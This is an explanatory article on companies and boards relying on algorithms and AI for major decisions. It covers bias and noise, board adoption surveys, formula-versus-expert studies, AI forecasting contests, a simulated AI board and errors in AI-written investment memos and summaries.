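# Relying on algorithms for major business decisions: claimed benefits, failures and board oversight

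## What it means to take business advice from an algorithm

An algorithmic adviser is any formula, statistical model or AI system whose output people use as advice on a decision. Lenders have scored loan applicants by formula since the middle of the twentieth century, and insurers and airlines have long used statistical models to set prices. In the 2020s, algorithmic advice began to cover a much wider range of decisions. A director can now describe a proposed acquisition or a disputed contract to a general-purpose AI system and have several pages of argument a minute later. Companies used to turn to their own executives, or to lawyers, bankers and consultants, for advice on whom to hire, what to buy, how to price and whether to fight over a contract.

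### Three kinds of adviser

A scoring formula or statistical model predicts one number, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the number of coats a shop will sell next week. It takes a fixed list of facts about the case, gives each a weight and combines them into a score. Analysts usually get the weights by fitting the formula to past cases with known outcomes, though sometimes experts choose them.

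A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It produces its answer a fragment at a time, computing each one from the question, any documents the user has supplied and the text so far. Developers train it first to continue existing text and then to continue a question with a useful answer.

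In most current products, an AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can act as well as write. It splits a request into steps, carries one out, reads the result and moves on to the next. Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025) describes an example from retail banking in which a customer chats about a payment and the assistant breaks down the request, plans the transaction and executes it. A purchasing agent that compares suppliers and then places the order works the same way.

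If a loan-default model has scored ten thousand loans, anyone with the data can count how often it was right. A language model's opinion on a single merger has no such track record, and its wording is little help in judging whether it is sound. Gulf News' *AI is entering the boardroom, but can executives trust its advice?* points out that advice based on incomplete or outdated data can sound just as convincing as advice based on good data.

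### Prediction, decision and delegation

Deciding what to do requires goals and costs as well as a prediction of what will happen. Suppose a company can sue a supplier for $10 million or accept a settlement of $3.5 million, and a model estimates a 60% chance of winning. If the lawsuit costs $2 million whatever the outcome, suing is worth on average 0.6 × 10 − 2 = $4 million, half a million more than the offer. Given the same prediction, a company with plenty of cash might sue, but one that would breach its loan terms by losing $2 million, or that needs the supplier's goodwill next year, might sensibly settle.

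The example also shows how much the decision can depend on an accurate prediction. The two options break even at a 55% chance of winning, so if the model's estimate is more than five percentage points too high, suing is the worse choice even for the company with plenty of cash.

Scoring formulas only make predictions, while language models generally also recommend decisions. If a director asks one whether to settle, its recommendation will depend on assumptions about goals and costs that perhaps nobody at the company has stated.

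How much of a decision the algorithm takes is its level of delegation. There are four.

- **It informs.** People receive a forecast or an analysis and decide for themselves. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, which draws on conversations with more than 50 board chairs and other senior directors in 2024, describes an Austrian chair who had a language model simulate scenarios for a proposed acquisition. The exercise helped the board conclude that the deal exceeded its appetite for risk.
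- **It recommends.** A hiring model ranks 400 applicants and proposes ten for interview, and the recruiter is free to choose others.
- **It decides unless a person objects.** A retailer's pricing system posts new prices at midnight unless the manager responsible blocks them beforehand.
- **It decides alone.** A bank's fraud model declines a card payment in a fraction of a second, and no employee looks at the case unless the customer complains.

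Companies do not necessarily delegate more to more advanced technology. Fairly simple fraud models make millions of decisions a day on their own, while the language models that directors consult mostly provide information. Actual delegation can also differ from what a company's procedures specify. A recruiter who has always followed the model's shortlist has in effect delegated the decision to it.

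### Bias, noise and unfair discrimination

Bias is error that leans consistently in one direction, as when a sales forecast comes in about 10% too high every year. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case by different people, or by one person at different times. For example, two underwriters at the same insurer might quote $9,000 and $14,000 for the same risk. Unfair discrimination is the unfair treatment of a group of people, as when a hiring model scores women below equally qualified men.

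Many people also use "bias" to mean unfair discrimination. This causes confusion because a forecast can be consistently far too high or too low without treating any group unfairly, and a model whose errors cancel out over all applicants can still treat some of them unfairly. Noise is the easiest of these faults to remove, since a fixed formula always gives the same score for the same inputs. But a systematic error in the formula affects every case it scores, whereas the errors of a group of people might partly cancel out.

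Incomplete data is enough to bias advice. INSEAD Knowledge describes a board that approved a health and safety plan based on surveys of the firm's own employees, which left out its contractors. Incident rates fell in-house but rose at the contractors' sites. The example doesn't depend on AI, but an algorithm using the same surveys would have had the same gap in its data.

### The case for algorithmic advice, and the objection

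Advocates claim that algorithmic advisers absorb more data than people can and are free of human bias. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), an article for the business magazine Fortune, quotes Joanne McEnteggart, a senior manager at IQ-EQ, a company that provides services to investment funds and administers some 30,000 board meetings a year. McEnteggart says that AI can "assimilate information quickly and dissect years of data", and that it "removes emotion, stress, and bias" and can challenge directors whose choices appear to contradict the evidence.

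The claim about data matters especially to boards, because directors work part-time and depend on management for most of what they know about the company. Jørgensen (2026) argues in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that AI narrows the gap between directors and management by giving directors analytical capacity that only management used to have. (Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards.) One chair pointed out to INSEAD's researchers that an AI system trained only on management's data can hardly make a board independent of management.

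The claim about bias conflates emotion, stress and bias. Emotion and stress come and go, so they probably cause noise at least as much as bias, and a system without either can still be biased. Some of the uses that Birchall reports do not need an unbiased system. Brian Stafford, who runs the board-software company Diligent, describes a chief executive who has AI play an activist investor, and a director at an acquisitive company who asks it to argue against every deal. Stafford says this spares the board an awkward argument, because nobody at the table has to play devil's advocate.

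Mark Freebairn, head of the board practice at the search firm Odgers, raises the main objection. Freebairn told Birchall that people assume AI is impartial, but asked, "How can you test what an algorithm tells you is right?" Freebairn also fears a new kind of groupthink, in which directors lean on a tool that few of them understand. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) asked directors of US public companies to pick up to three AI risks that most concerned them, and 35% chose overreliance on AI outputs and the weakening of human judgement. More chose cybersecurity, data privacy and intellectual property (69%) and heavy investment without clear returns (44%).

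Freebairn's question can be answered for some advisers. A company can compare a model's predictions of loan defaults with what borrowers went on to do. The question is hardest to answer for advice about one-off choices, the kind that tend to reach a board, because the outcome arrives years later and nobody learns how the rejected option would have turned out.

Critics also call such advice unaccountable, and there are three separate ways in which it can be.

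When business advice comes from an algorithm, there may be no person to hold responsible for it. A lawyer or valuer who gives bad advice can face questions, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. "A bot cannot be held personally responsible in law," concedes McEnteggart, an advocate. *Faster, Smarter, Safer?* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, says of directors' duties in the UK that an AI tool can help a director prepare, but responsibility stays with the directors. That principle does not help directors who do not know they are hearing a machine's opinion. Mondaq's *The Board Director's Playbook* describes a hypothetical director who, on the way to a board meeting, asks a chatbot about a confidential acquisition. The reply overlooks an important problem and is far too reassuring. The director repeats its conclusion to the board without mentioning the source, and the other directors take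 it for a colleague's considered view.

An algorithm's reasons for a recommendation may be impossible to check. An analyst can read every weight in a ten-weight formula, but a large language model has billions of weights, and no one can fully trace how they produced a given recommendation. The model will give reasons if asked, and these may be good ones that a director can weigh like any other argument. But they are also generated text, and may not describe the computation that produced the original answer.

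Responsibility for a decision may be so divided that nobody is held accountable. In an acquisition, for example, one firm might build the model, another supply the data, the company's own analysts adapt the model, a manager accept its output and the board approve the deal. If the acquisition fails, each can blame somebody else. This can happen even with a simple formula that everyone understands.

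### How far boards have gone

Published figures for the share of boards or directors using AI range from 8% to 92%, mostly because surveyors asked different people different questions.

The low figures concern official use. Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026), a bulletin from a Canadian law firm, reports a study published by the exchange operator Nasdaq in May 2026, in which 10% of respondents were using AI in connection with board work, 46% were exploring, testing or planning to use it, and 40% had no current plans to. Morrison's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) describes what is very probably the same study, a virtual roundtable and benchmarking survey that Nasdaq ran with the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and in-house lawyers. Neither gives the number of respondents, so the percentages deserve some caution.

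Fasken also quotes a figure of 8% for boards with an approved AI tool, which comes from an earlier survey by Nasdaq. *Global Governance Pulse* (2026) collected 701 responses in November and December 2025, nearly three-quarters of them from board members. Another 46% of respondents said their boards were evaluating tools, 34% had no plans for the next twelve months and 12% were unsure. Among the 8%, the main uses were summarising information (71%) and preparing minutes (57%). Only 16% of them, or roughly nine of the 701 respondents, used AI to find new insights, so approved AI that did anything like advising a board was very rare at the end of 2025.

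OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey*, which surveyed 531 governance professionals and closed on June 1, 2026, found that 92% of directors had themselves used AI for board work in the previous six months. OnBoard sells board software, and people who answer its questionnaires may be keener on technology than most, so the true share is probably lower. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports on a survey in which about 45% of directors had used generative AI, which produces new text or images, to prepare for discussions or to benchmark competitors and markets. Roughly 30% had used it to summarise board materials.

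Companies seem to be unaware of much of this use. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports a survey from March and April 2026 of mainly company secretaries and in-house lawyers at 92 public and 14 private companies. Among the public companies, 47% did not expressly support AI in board work. When asked whether their directors had used AI for meeting-related tasks in the past six months, 71% of the 73 public-company respondents who answered did not know. A chair who wants to know how much algorithmic advice reaches the board will probably have to ask each director.

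Board Intelligence surveyed 405 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs at companies with revenues above £50 million in the UK, the US, the Nordic countries and the Middle East, and published the results in June 2026. Pantelides (2026), in *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices*, reports that 84% said their boards had discussed which decisions should stay with people. According to Birchall, 49% said their board was actively reviewing the question. A handful of organisations, including Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, have given an AI system a seat on the board.

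The best-documented case at a large listed company, Lloyds Banking Group, is more modest. In April 2026 Lloyds became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, to acknowledge using an AI agent, supplied by Board Intelligence, to support its board. Quinn reports in *Lloyds Trials AI "Boardroom Bot" in FTSE First* that the system has access to confidential board material inside a controlled environment and is intended for uses including financial analysis, acquisitions, cybersecurity and risk oversight. Pippa Begg, chief executive of Board Intelligence, said it could reduce human bias in board decisions, including decisions on deals. Lloyds promised less in a statement to Retail Banker International, in which its corporate governance director, Nicola Putland, said the bank was "trialling" AI tools to prepare better for discussions, through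 faster analysis and a broader range of perspectives.

For now, the Lloyds system mainly gives executives information to prepare for meetings, although the suppliers and the press call it an agent. Begg expects a later version to interrupt discussions and warn directors that they are falling into a trap, but considers a formal vote for AI "a dangerous leap". Board Intelligence has itself described most AI in governance so far as useful but limited, because it helps directors read board packs (the papers they receive before a meeting) faster but does not fundamentally change how boards challenge what is in them.

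## Whether models predict business outcomes better than people

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since the 1950s, and in most of their studies the formula predicted at least as well as the expert. The comparisons are mostly of decisions that organisations make repeatedly, such as hiring. More recently, researchers have tried using machine learning to choose company directors, and AI systems have competed against the best human forecasters in forecasting contests.

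### Formulas against expert judgement

The American psychologist Paul Meehl prompted this research with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert reviews the facts of a case and forms an overall judgement, as a doctor does with a patient or a manager with a job applicant. In statistical, or mechanical, prediction, a formula combines the facts the same way for every case.

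Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that formulas predicted human health and behaviour about 10% more accurately than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially more accurate in 33–47% of studies and the expert in 6–16%, with no large difference in the rest. Formulas kept their advantage regardless of the task or the experts' experience, and experts did relatively worse when their information included an interview. Meehl gave a lower figure for the share of the 136 studies that favoured the expert, 5% at most, in a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

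The most useful evidence for a company is about hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies in which experts and formulas used much the same information to predict how employees or students would perform. It measured accuracy by the validity coefficient, the correlation between predictions and later performance, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones.

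| Outcome predicted | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, 57% higher than the experts' 0.28, even though the experts knew the jobs and the organisations and in many cases had more information about the applicants. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that when an employer hires three applicants in ten, combining the information by judgement instead of by formula loses about a quarter of the extra good hires that the selection process would otherwise bring.

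Neither method predicted very much, though. For job performance, the formula accounted for about 19% of the differences between people and the experts for about 8% (the squares of their correlations). The evidence is also limited to 25 samples in 17 studies, some of them small and the oldest from 1943. A formula fits the sample it came from better than it fits new people, and when the researchers made their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the outcomes, although it did not reverse. Experts also sometimes predict clearly better, as in one study of 38 students where the faculty's ratings had a validity of 0.74, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

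### Why a simple formula can win

Unlike people, a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time. A recruiter might rely heavily on one applicant's work history but barely look at the next applicant's if that person interviewed well.

To show how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy, psychologists collect an expert's past ratings, estimate the average weight the expert gave to each fact, and apply those weights to new cases. The resulting formula is based only on the expert's own judgments, yet it usually predicts better than the expert does. According to the research that Kuncel and colleagues review, whatever experts add beyond a simple weighting of the facts has close to no predictive value, although it could in principle include real insight, such as a good reason to discount one applicant's test score.

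The weights in a formula do not have to be very precise. Several formulas in the hiring studies gave each of an applicant's scores equal weight. A company with too few past hires to estimate weights can take them from published research, or ask several experts to agree on them in advance. Experts are still useful for gathering facts, because most of the loss in accuracy seems to occur when they combine those facts. So a company could sensibly have managers interview applicants and rate them on each point, then use a formula to combine the ratings.

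Managers often object that jobs and circumstances change while a formula stays the same. Kuncel and colleagues answer that the qualities that make a good manager have changed little over decades, and that a weighted sum still predicts well when its weights are somewhat out of date, unless a factor that used to help performance starts to hurt it. This is convincing for hiring but less so for forecasting sales during a price war, for example, when a relationship between price and demand that held for years might break down within a week.

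Inconsistency is a form of noise, and noise adds to the total error in the same way that bias does:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error of a set of forecasts of the same quantity, and noise is their standard deviation, or how far they typically lie from their average. Each forecast's error is the bias plus that forecast's deviation from the average. The average squared error is therefore the bias squared plus the noise squared, because the cross term averages to zero when deviations above and below the average cancel.

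Suppose a retailer's analysts forecast sales of a new coat, in hundreds. Their forecasts are 5 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so their mean squared error is 5² + 20² = 425. A model's forecasts are 10 too high on average, but with a standard deviation of only 5, so its mean squared error is 10² + 5² = 125. The model is much more accurate overall, despite having twice the bias. Unforeseeable events, such as a warm winter, add the same amount to both totals, so they don't change which is more accurate.

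Advocates therefore don't need to claim, as some do, that algorithms remove human bias. A biased model can be worth using if it is consistent enough, and a company that has measured a consistent bias can subtract it from the model's predictions. That would reduce the model's error to 25, while the analysts' would still be 400.

The ranking can reverse, however, when a company cares about the total of many forecasts, because bias can then do more damage than noise. If the retailer forecasts 100 different coats to decide how much warehouse space to rent, independent errors mostly cancel. The scatter of the average forecast falls to a tenth of what it was, 2 for the analysts and 0.5 for the model, but the bias stays the same. The analysts' squared error is now 25 + 4 = 29, and the model's is just over 100.

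### Machine learning and the choice of directors

In the study closest to the work of boards, *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning*, Erel, Stern and colleagues (2021) examined whether algorithms could predict which new directors would do badly. They assembled data on about 41,000 appointments of independent directors to US public company boards between 2000 and 2014, with voting results for 24,054 of them. They trained several algorithms on the appointments up to 2011 and tested them on the 5,578 from 2012 to 2014. The algorithms used only facts about the person, the board and the company that a nominating committee could have known at the time.

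A director's performance is hard to measure because boards act collectively, and outsiders can rarely tell what any one member contributed. The researchers used shareholder votes, taking a director's average support in re-elections over the first three years and subtracting the average for all directors standing for re-election at that company. Nearly everyone wins these elections, with about 95% of the vote on average, so the differences are small. The best-performing type of algorithm combines many simple decision trees. Directors whose predicted support was in the bottom 1% went on to receive 3.1 percentage points less support than their colleagues, and those in the top 1% received 1.2 points more.

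An ordinary regression, the kind of simple formula that does well in hiring, could not separate good appointments from bad ones. Erel and colleagues suggest that many characteristics of the person, the board and the company matter in combination, and that no theory specifies in advance which combinations matter. Simple formulas are therefore not always enough, although in this case the researchers had thousands of past appointments from which a more complex model could learn.

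Accurate predictions about appointed directors do not prove that the algorithm would have chosen better ones, because nobody observes how the candidates a board passed over would have performed. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, a "label" being the known outcome of a past case. It also affects hiring and lending, where a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The missing outcomes would matter less if boards chose at random, but boards might notice something that the data lacks, such as how a candidate came across in conversation. In that case, a candidate who was appointed despite looking weak on paper could be better than rejected candidates who looked equally weak.

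Erel and colleagues built a pool of plausible alternatives for each board appointment. Each pool consisted of people who had joined the board of a smaller company within a year of the appointment, where that company had its headquarters within 100 miles of the one making the appointment. They were evidently available and willing to travel to the area, and most would probably have preferred the larger company, since larger companies tend to offer more pay and prestige. The average pool contained 147 candidates. Erel and colleagues used the votes these candidates received at the smaller companies as a stand-in for the votes they would have received at the larger one.

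Appointees in the bottom tenth of predictions ranked on average at the 23rd percentile of this comparison group, and those in the top tenth at the 80th. So boards had regularly appointed people whose poor results were predictable, even though better candidates were probably available nearby. Compared with the directors the algorithm would have picked, the predictably unpopular ones were more likely to be men, had larger networks and sat on more boards. Companies with weaker governance appointed more of them.

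How much weight a nominating committee should give this result depends on whether votes measure performance or popularity. The researchers checked the predictions against share prices. Around the announcement of an appointment, the company's shares fell by an average of 1.94% relative to expectations if the algorithm put the new director in the bottom tenth, and rose by 0.75% for the top tenth. This supports the predictions, but share prices still reflect investors' opinions. An earlier draft of the paper also linked the votes to company profits. The stand-in votes are imperfect too, because a director who is popular at a small manufacturer might be a poor fit for a large bank. The study was retrospective and no board acted on the algorithm's advice. The researchers stress that algorithms should complement human judgement.

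### AI systems against the best human forecasters

A model of this type needs thousands of comparable cases with known outcomes. Language models can attempt questions that have no such record, for example whether a regulator will approve a product by June. Researchers test them by putting such questions to both people and AI systems, then checking the forecasts against what happens.

These tests measure models against superforecasters, a small group of people who are consistently good at forecasting. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable predictions from political and economic experts, and he found that specialists in a subject did barely better than chance. He later identified the superforecasters and gave them their name. He is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters on questions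 whose answers nobody yet knows.

ForecastBench scores forecasts by squaring the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaging the squares with an adjustment for difficulty, and converting the result to an index. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people. Ordinary language models with no special preparation scored a little over 61. Harford notes that all these scores are closer to guesswork than to perfection.

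In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning and produce a final probability.

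ForecastBench has two kinds of question. It generates "dataset" questions automatically from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes "market" questions from public forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. By May 2026, AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions, which suit computers because much of the work is looking up past figures and finding the base rate. Market questions more often require judgement about a single unusual event. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the typical superforecaster on those too, but the difference was well within the range of chance. The Forecasting Research Institute considers the results more consistent with equality than with an AI lead.

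Earlier claims that models predict better than people have not held up well. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a test on 177 past questions in which a language model had a slightly lower error than a crowd of human forecasters, 0.0934 against 0.0952. But the model's figure included a statistical correction that the crowd's did not, and without it the model's error was 0.0999, higher than the crowd's.

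The July finding also drew objections, most forcefully from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores all come from July 2024, when superforecasters answered one set of questions, largely alone and with little chance to revise. The AI systems answered different questions up to two years later. Superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives, and both practices improve their accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, but no results appear to have been published by early December.

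Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions are as demanding as they sound. Some, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend on well-kept records much as dataset questions do.

The other main objection is that a system could score well by repeating betting prices. ForecastBench includes a recent price with each market question, and the price of a bet that pays out if an event happens is a reasonable estimate of the event's probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that anyone who repeated these prices would have scored about 71 on the market questions as of August 2026, against 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had received. None did demonstrably better after allowing for the few that would look good by luck in so many tests.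 Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the price when each was tested alone, which Dominus thinks is fair because others had singled them out beforehand.

The superforecasters had seen the prices too, so this does not show that they are better than the AI. But it matters to companies, because their own questions rarely have a betting market. ForecastBench runs some basic language models both with and without the price. Dominus found that they scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time. These models lack the research tools of a system like Cassi's, so the figures probably exaggerate how much the best systems would lose without the price. Still, a company that buys AI forecasts should ask how they perform on questions that have no betting market.

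A Financial Times test had a similar result, according to Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters. The newspaper compared an AI system with market prices and superforecasters on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The system only matched the market, and its written reasoning for one decision included a statement that it relied heavily on market-based figures. Good Judgment says the superforecasters did better than the market.

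Live contests avoid the problem of the old human scores. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at almost the same time. In the contest that Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes, ten professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with one another, while the AI systems could not see the professionals' forecasts. Some questions were close to business, for instance how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. The organisers combined the forecasts of the ten professionals and those of the ten best AI systems, and compared the two teams with this score:

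100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20.03, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 the score was −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals nevertheless outscored every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring.

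Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a major open forecasting contest. A single contest involves a good deal of luck. But together with the professionals' vanishing lead, this result is much stronger evidence than ForecastBench alone that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-term questions with clear answers.

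AI forecasters are also far cheaper than human ones. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch that estimated the chance of respiratory infections in the US halving by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Human superforecasters would have charged thousands of dollars and taken weeks. A company could therefore get forecasts on many questions that it would never have paid people to study. But a director who asks an everyday chatbot may get a less accurate forecast. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems.

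### From forecasts to one-off strategic choices

Most questions in forecasting contests are about whether something will happen. A board considering an acquisition needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if the company buys and what will happen if it does not. AI systems have a much weaker record on these. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts the author consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. The institute is working on a new test.

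Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a board that wants to know how much difference its own decision would make. Companies often expand abroad when business at home is going well, and such a company will probably do well next year whether it expands or not. A system could therefore correctly predict higher profits for companies that expand, even if the expansion itself contributes nothing.

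Forecasts of the difference a decision will make are very hard to check, because nobody sees both what happens with the decision and what happens without it. Erel and colleagues faced the same difficulty, known as the selective-labels problem, but they could look at what happened to similar people on similar boards. A merger that would reshape an industry may have no close equivalent. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get round this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on. Nobody knows how well the results will apply to companies.

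The accuracy of AI over longer periods is also mostly unknown, because researchers have concentrated on short-term forecasts, largely to avoid waiting decades for results. The questions in Metaculus' spring contest were all settled within about five months, whereas a company may need years to learn whether an acquisition or a new factory has succeeded.

Good forecasters also differ by amounts that can change a decision. On the question about respiratory infections, FutureSearch's system estimated 7%, a competitor's system 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5–10%, depending on how the question was read. Differences this small would not matter for most purposes. But in the earlier example of the supplier dispute, a company with plenty of cash should sue if its chance of winning is 60% and settle if it is 50%. Two competent forecasters could easily differ by that much on a complicated case, and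 the company could not tell from the verdict which of them was right.

A board that buys a forecast, even an excellent one, can miss out on the thinking that goes into making it. Harford compares this to having a language model write an essay instead of drafting it oneself. Scenario planning is useful partly because it makes experts and decision-makers work through possible futures together. Directors who receive only a probability may be less prepared if events turn out differently.

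Boards can still use AI forecasts in one-off decisions for the questions that resemble those in the contests. In an acquisition, these might include whether the competition authority will approve the deal by the end of June, or whether interest rates will rise before the financing closes. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting firm Mantic already supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector. No contest has yet tested whether an AI system can predict what a combined business would be worth five years after an acquisition, or how much of that value the acquisition would have created.

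## Whether AI advisers make better use of large amounts of information

Forecasting contests pose short questions with clear answers, but a board considering an acquisition may have to work through several hundred pages. Advocates say AI gives better advice because it can absorb all of them. Overloaded board packs are a real problem, which an Australian court addressed in its judgment on the casino company Star Entertainment. A good adviser must read everything, pick out what matters, combine it correctly and notice what is missing. AI systems are clearly better than people at the reading. They are less dependable at picking out and combining information, and seem weakest at noticing what is missing.

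### An AI board against six human ones

The most direct comparison is *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025), a study from INSEAD, a business school in France, and the Wharton School in Pennsylvania. Six boards of human executives and one simulated board of AI agents received the same business case. The agents followed normal board procedure and talked to one another without human help, using a structured memory system.

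*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026), an article in the magazine Director, describes how the researchers compared the boards. Every board worked from the same agenda, was allowed two hours for its meeting and produced a transcript. The human boards assessed themselves, and independent human experts and AI assessors then rated every board on eight criteria: decision quality, ease of implementation, collective learning, directors' participation, use of facts, fairness of the process, depth of exploration and the chair's performance.

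The AI board did better than the human boards on almost everything. Both groups of assessors complained that the humans kept repeating themselves without settling on a strategy, whereas the AI board reached clear decisions and specified next steps and what to do if circumstances changed. The human boards rarely set concrete targets, while the AI board fitted its plans to the resources available. The humans also showed little sign of having studied the papers, whereas the AI agents quoted figures from them and resolved discrepancies as they went. The AI agents fell short in what the assessors called the "informal, interpersonal and cultural aspects of governance", such as building trust.

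The finding on use of facts is the most convincing because an assessor can check a transcript against the case papers. It fits what directors say about their own preparation, but executives in an exercise probably have less reason to read closely than directors with legal duties to a real company.

The ratings of decision quality are harder to interpret. No company carried out any of the decisions, so a clear, well-argued decision could have scored highly even if it was wrong. There was only one AI board, and another model or even a second run might have produced a different result. A single case also cannot show which kinds of problem suit AI. Presentation may have influenced the ratings too, because AI agents produce tidy prose, while a transcript of people talking is full of interruptions and half-finished sentences. One complaint about the human discussions was that they were hard to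 follow. AI assessors may favour text that resembles their own, though here the human experts largely agreed with them.

Yakubovich is cautious about what companies should do with the result. He told Stern that he could not see when anyone would be sure that AI would act without major or obvious mistakes. In the article, he and his colleagues recommend using AI boards to rehearse discussions and find blind spots, and do not expect them to replace human boards.

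### What summaries get wrong and what they leave out

Few boards will run a simulated meeting, but many directors already use AI to summarise their board papers. Whether they can rely on a summary depends on the total number of errors in it, and even a low error rate per sentence can produce several errors in a long summary.

Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI systems write 1,440 investment memos on 30 public companies. Each memo covered one quarter in roughly 1,000 words, and the systems could use only official documents such as the company's quarterly report and earnings release. An automated checker split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with those documents.

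| System | Claims per memo | Claims the documents contradict | Memos with at least one such claim | Such claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 3.0 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 1.5 |

More than 98% of claims passed without contradiction, yet about four memos in ten contained at least one false statement. If each of *n* claims had the same independent probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in a memo would be

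1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For the GPT-5.5 memos, this comes to 1 − 0.9823⁶³, or about 68%. Only 37% of the memos actually contained errors, because the errors clustered, averaging three per affected memo. A director still cannot tell from reading a memo whether it contains errors.

Wrong numbers made up between 61% and 88% of the contradicted claims, depending on the system. Miscalculated growth rates were also common. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found figures taken from the wrong row of a table, and operating cash flow confused with free cash flow, which deducts capital spending. Some memos presented events from after the reporting period as established facts.

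Human reviewers agreed with the checker on 188 of the 200 contradictions they examined. The paper leaves the results of its audit of "verified" claims blank, so the number of errors the checker missed is unknown. The checker could neither confirm nor contradict another 5–11% of claims. Invented claims would tend to fall into this group, since no document contradicts them, and they may be common in summaries of very long texts. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) tested summaries that six older models wrote of book-length texts, and 95% of the faithfulness errors were statements with no basis in the source.

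A summary can also mislead when every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose a language model condenses a 300-page file on a takeover target as follows:

> Revenue rose 14% to $200 million. Profit margins widened for the third year running. The company has no bank debt. Its largest customer has bought from it for eleven years.

All of this is true, but the summary omits footnote 31 in the file. According to the footnote, that customer provides 40% of the company's revenue and can cancel its contract within 90 days of a change of ownership. Buying the company would therefore put $80 million of its revenue at risk. Checking each sentence of the summary against the file would not reveal the omission.

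*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summarising changes an investment judgement. A small language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compressed 300 management commentaries from the quarterly filings of large US companies to about 4% of their length. Two other small models judged from the full text whether the outlook for the shares was good, neutral or bad, then judged again from the summary. The judgement changed for 31.5% of the filings. The models do not always give the same answer twice, but when they reread the full text instead, their judgement changed only 7.0% of the time. For transcripts of calls between executives and investors, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

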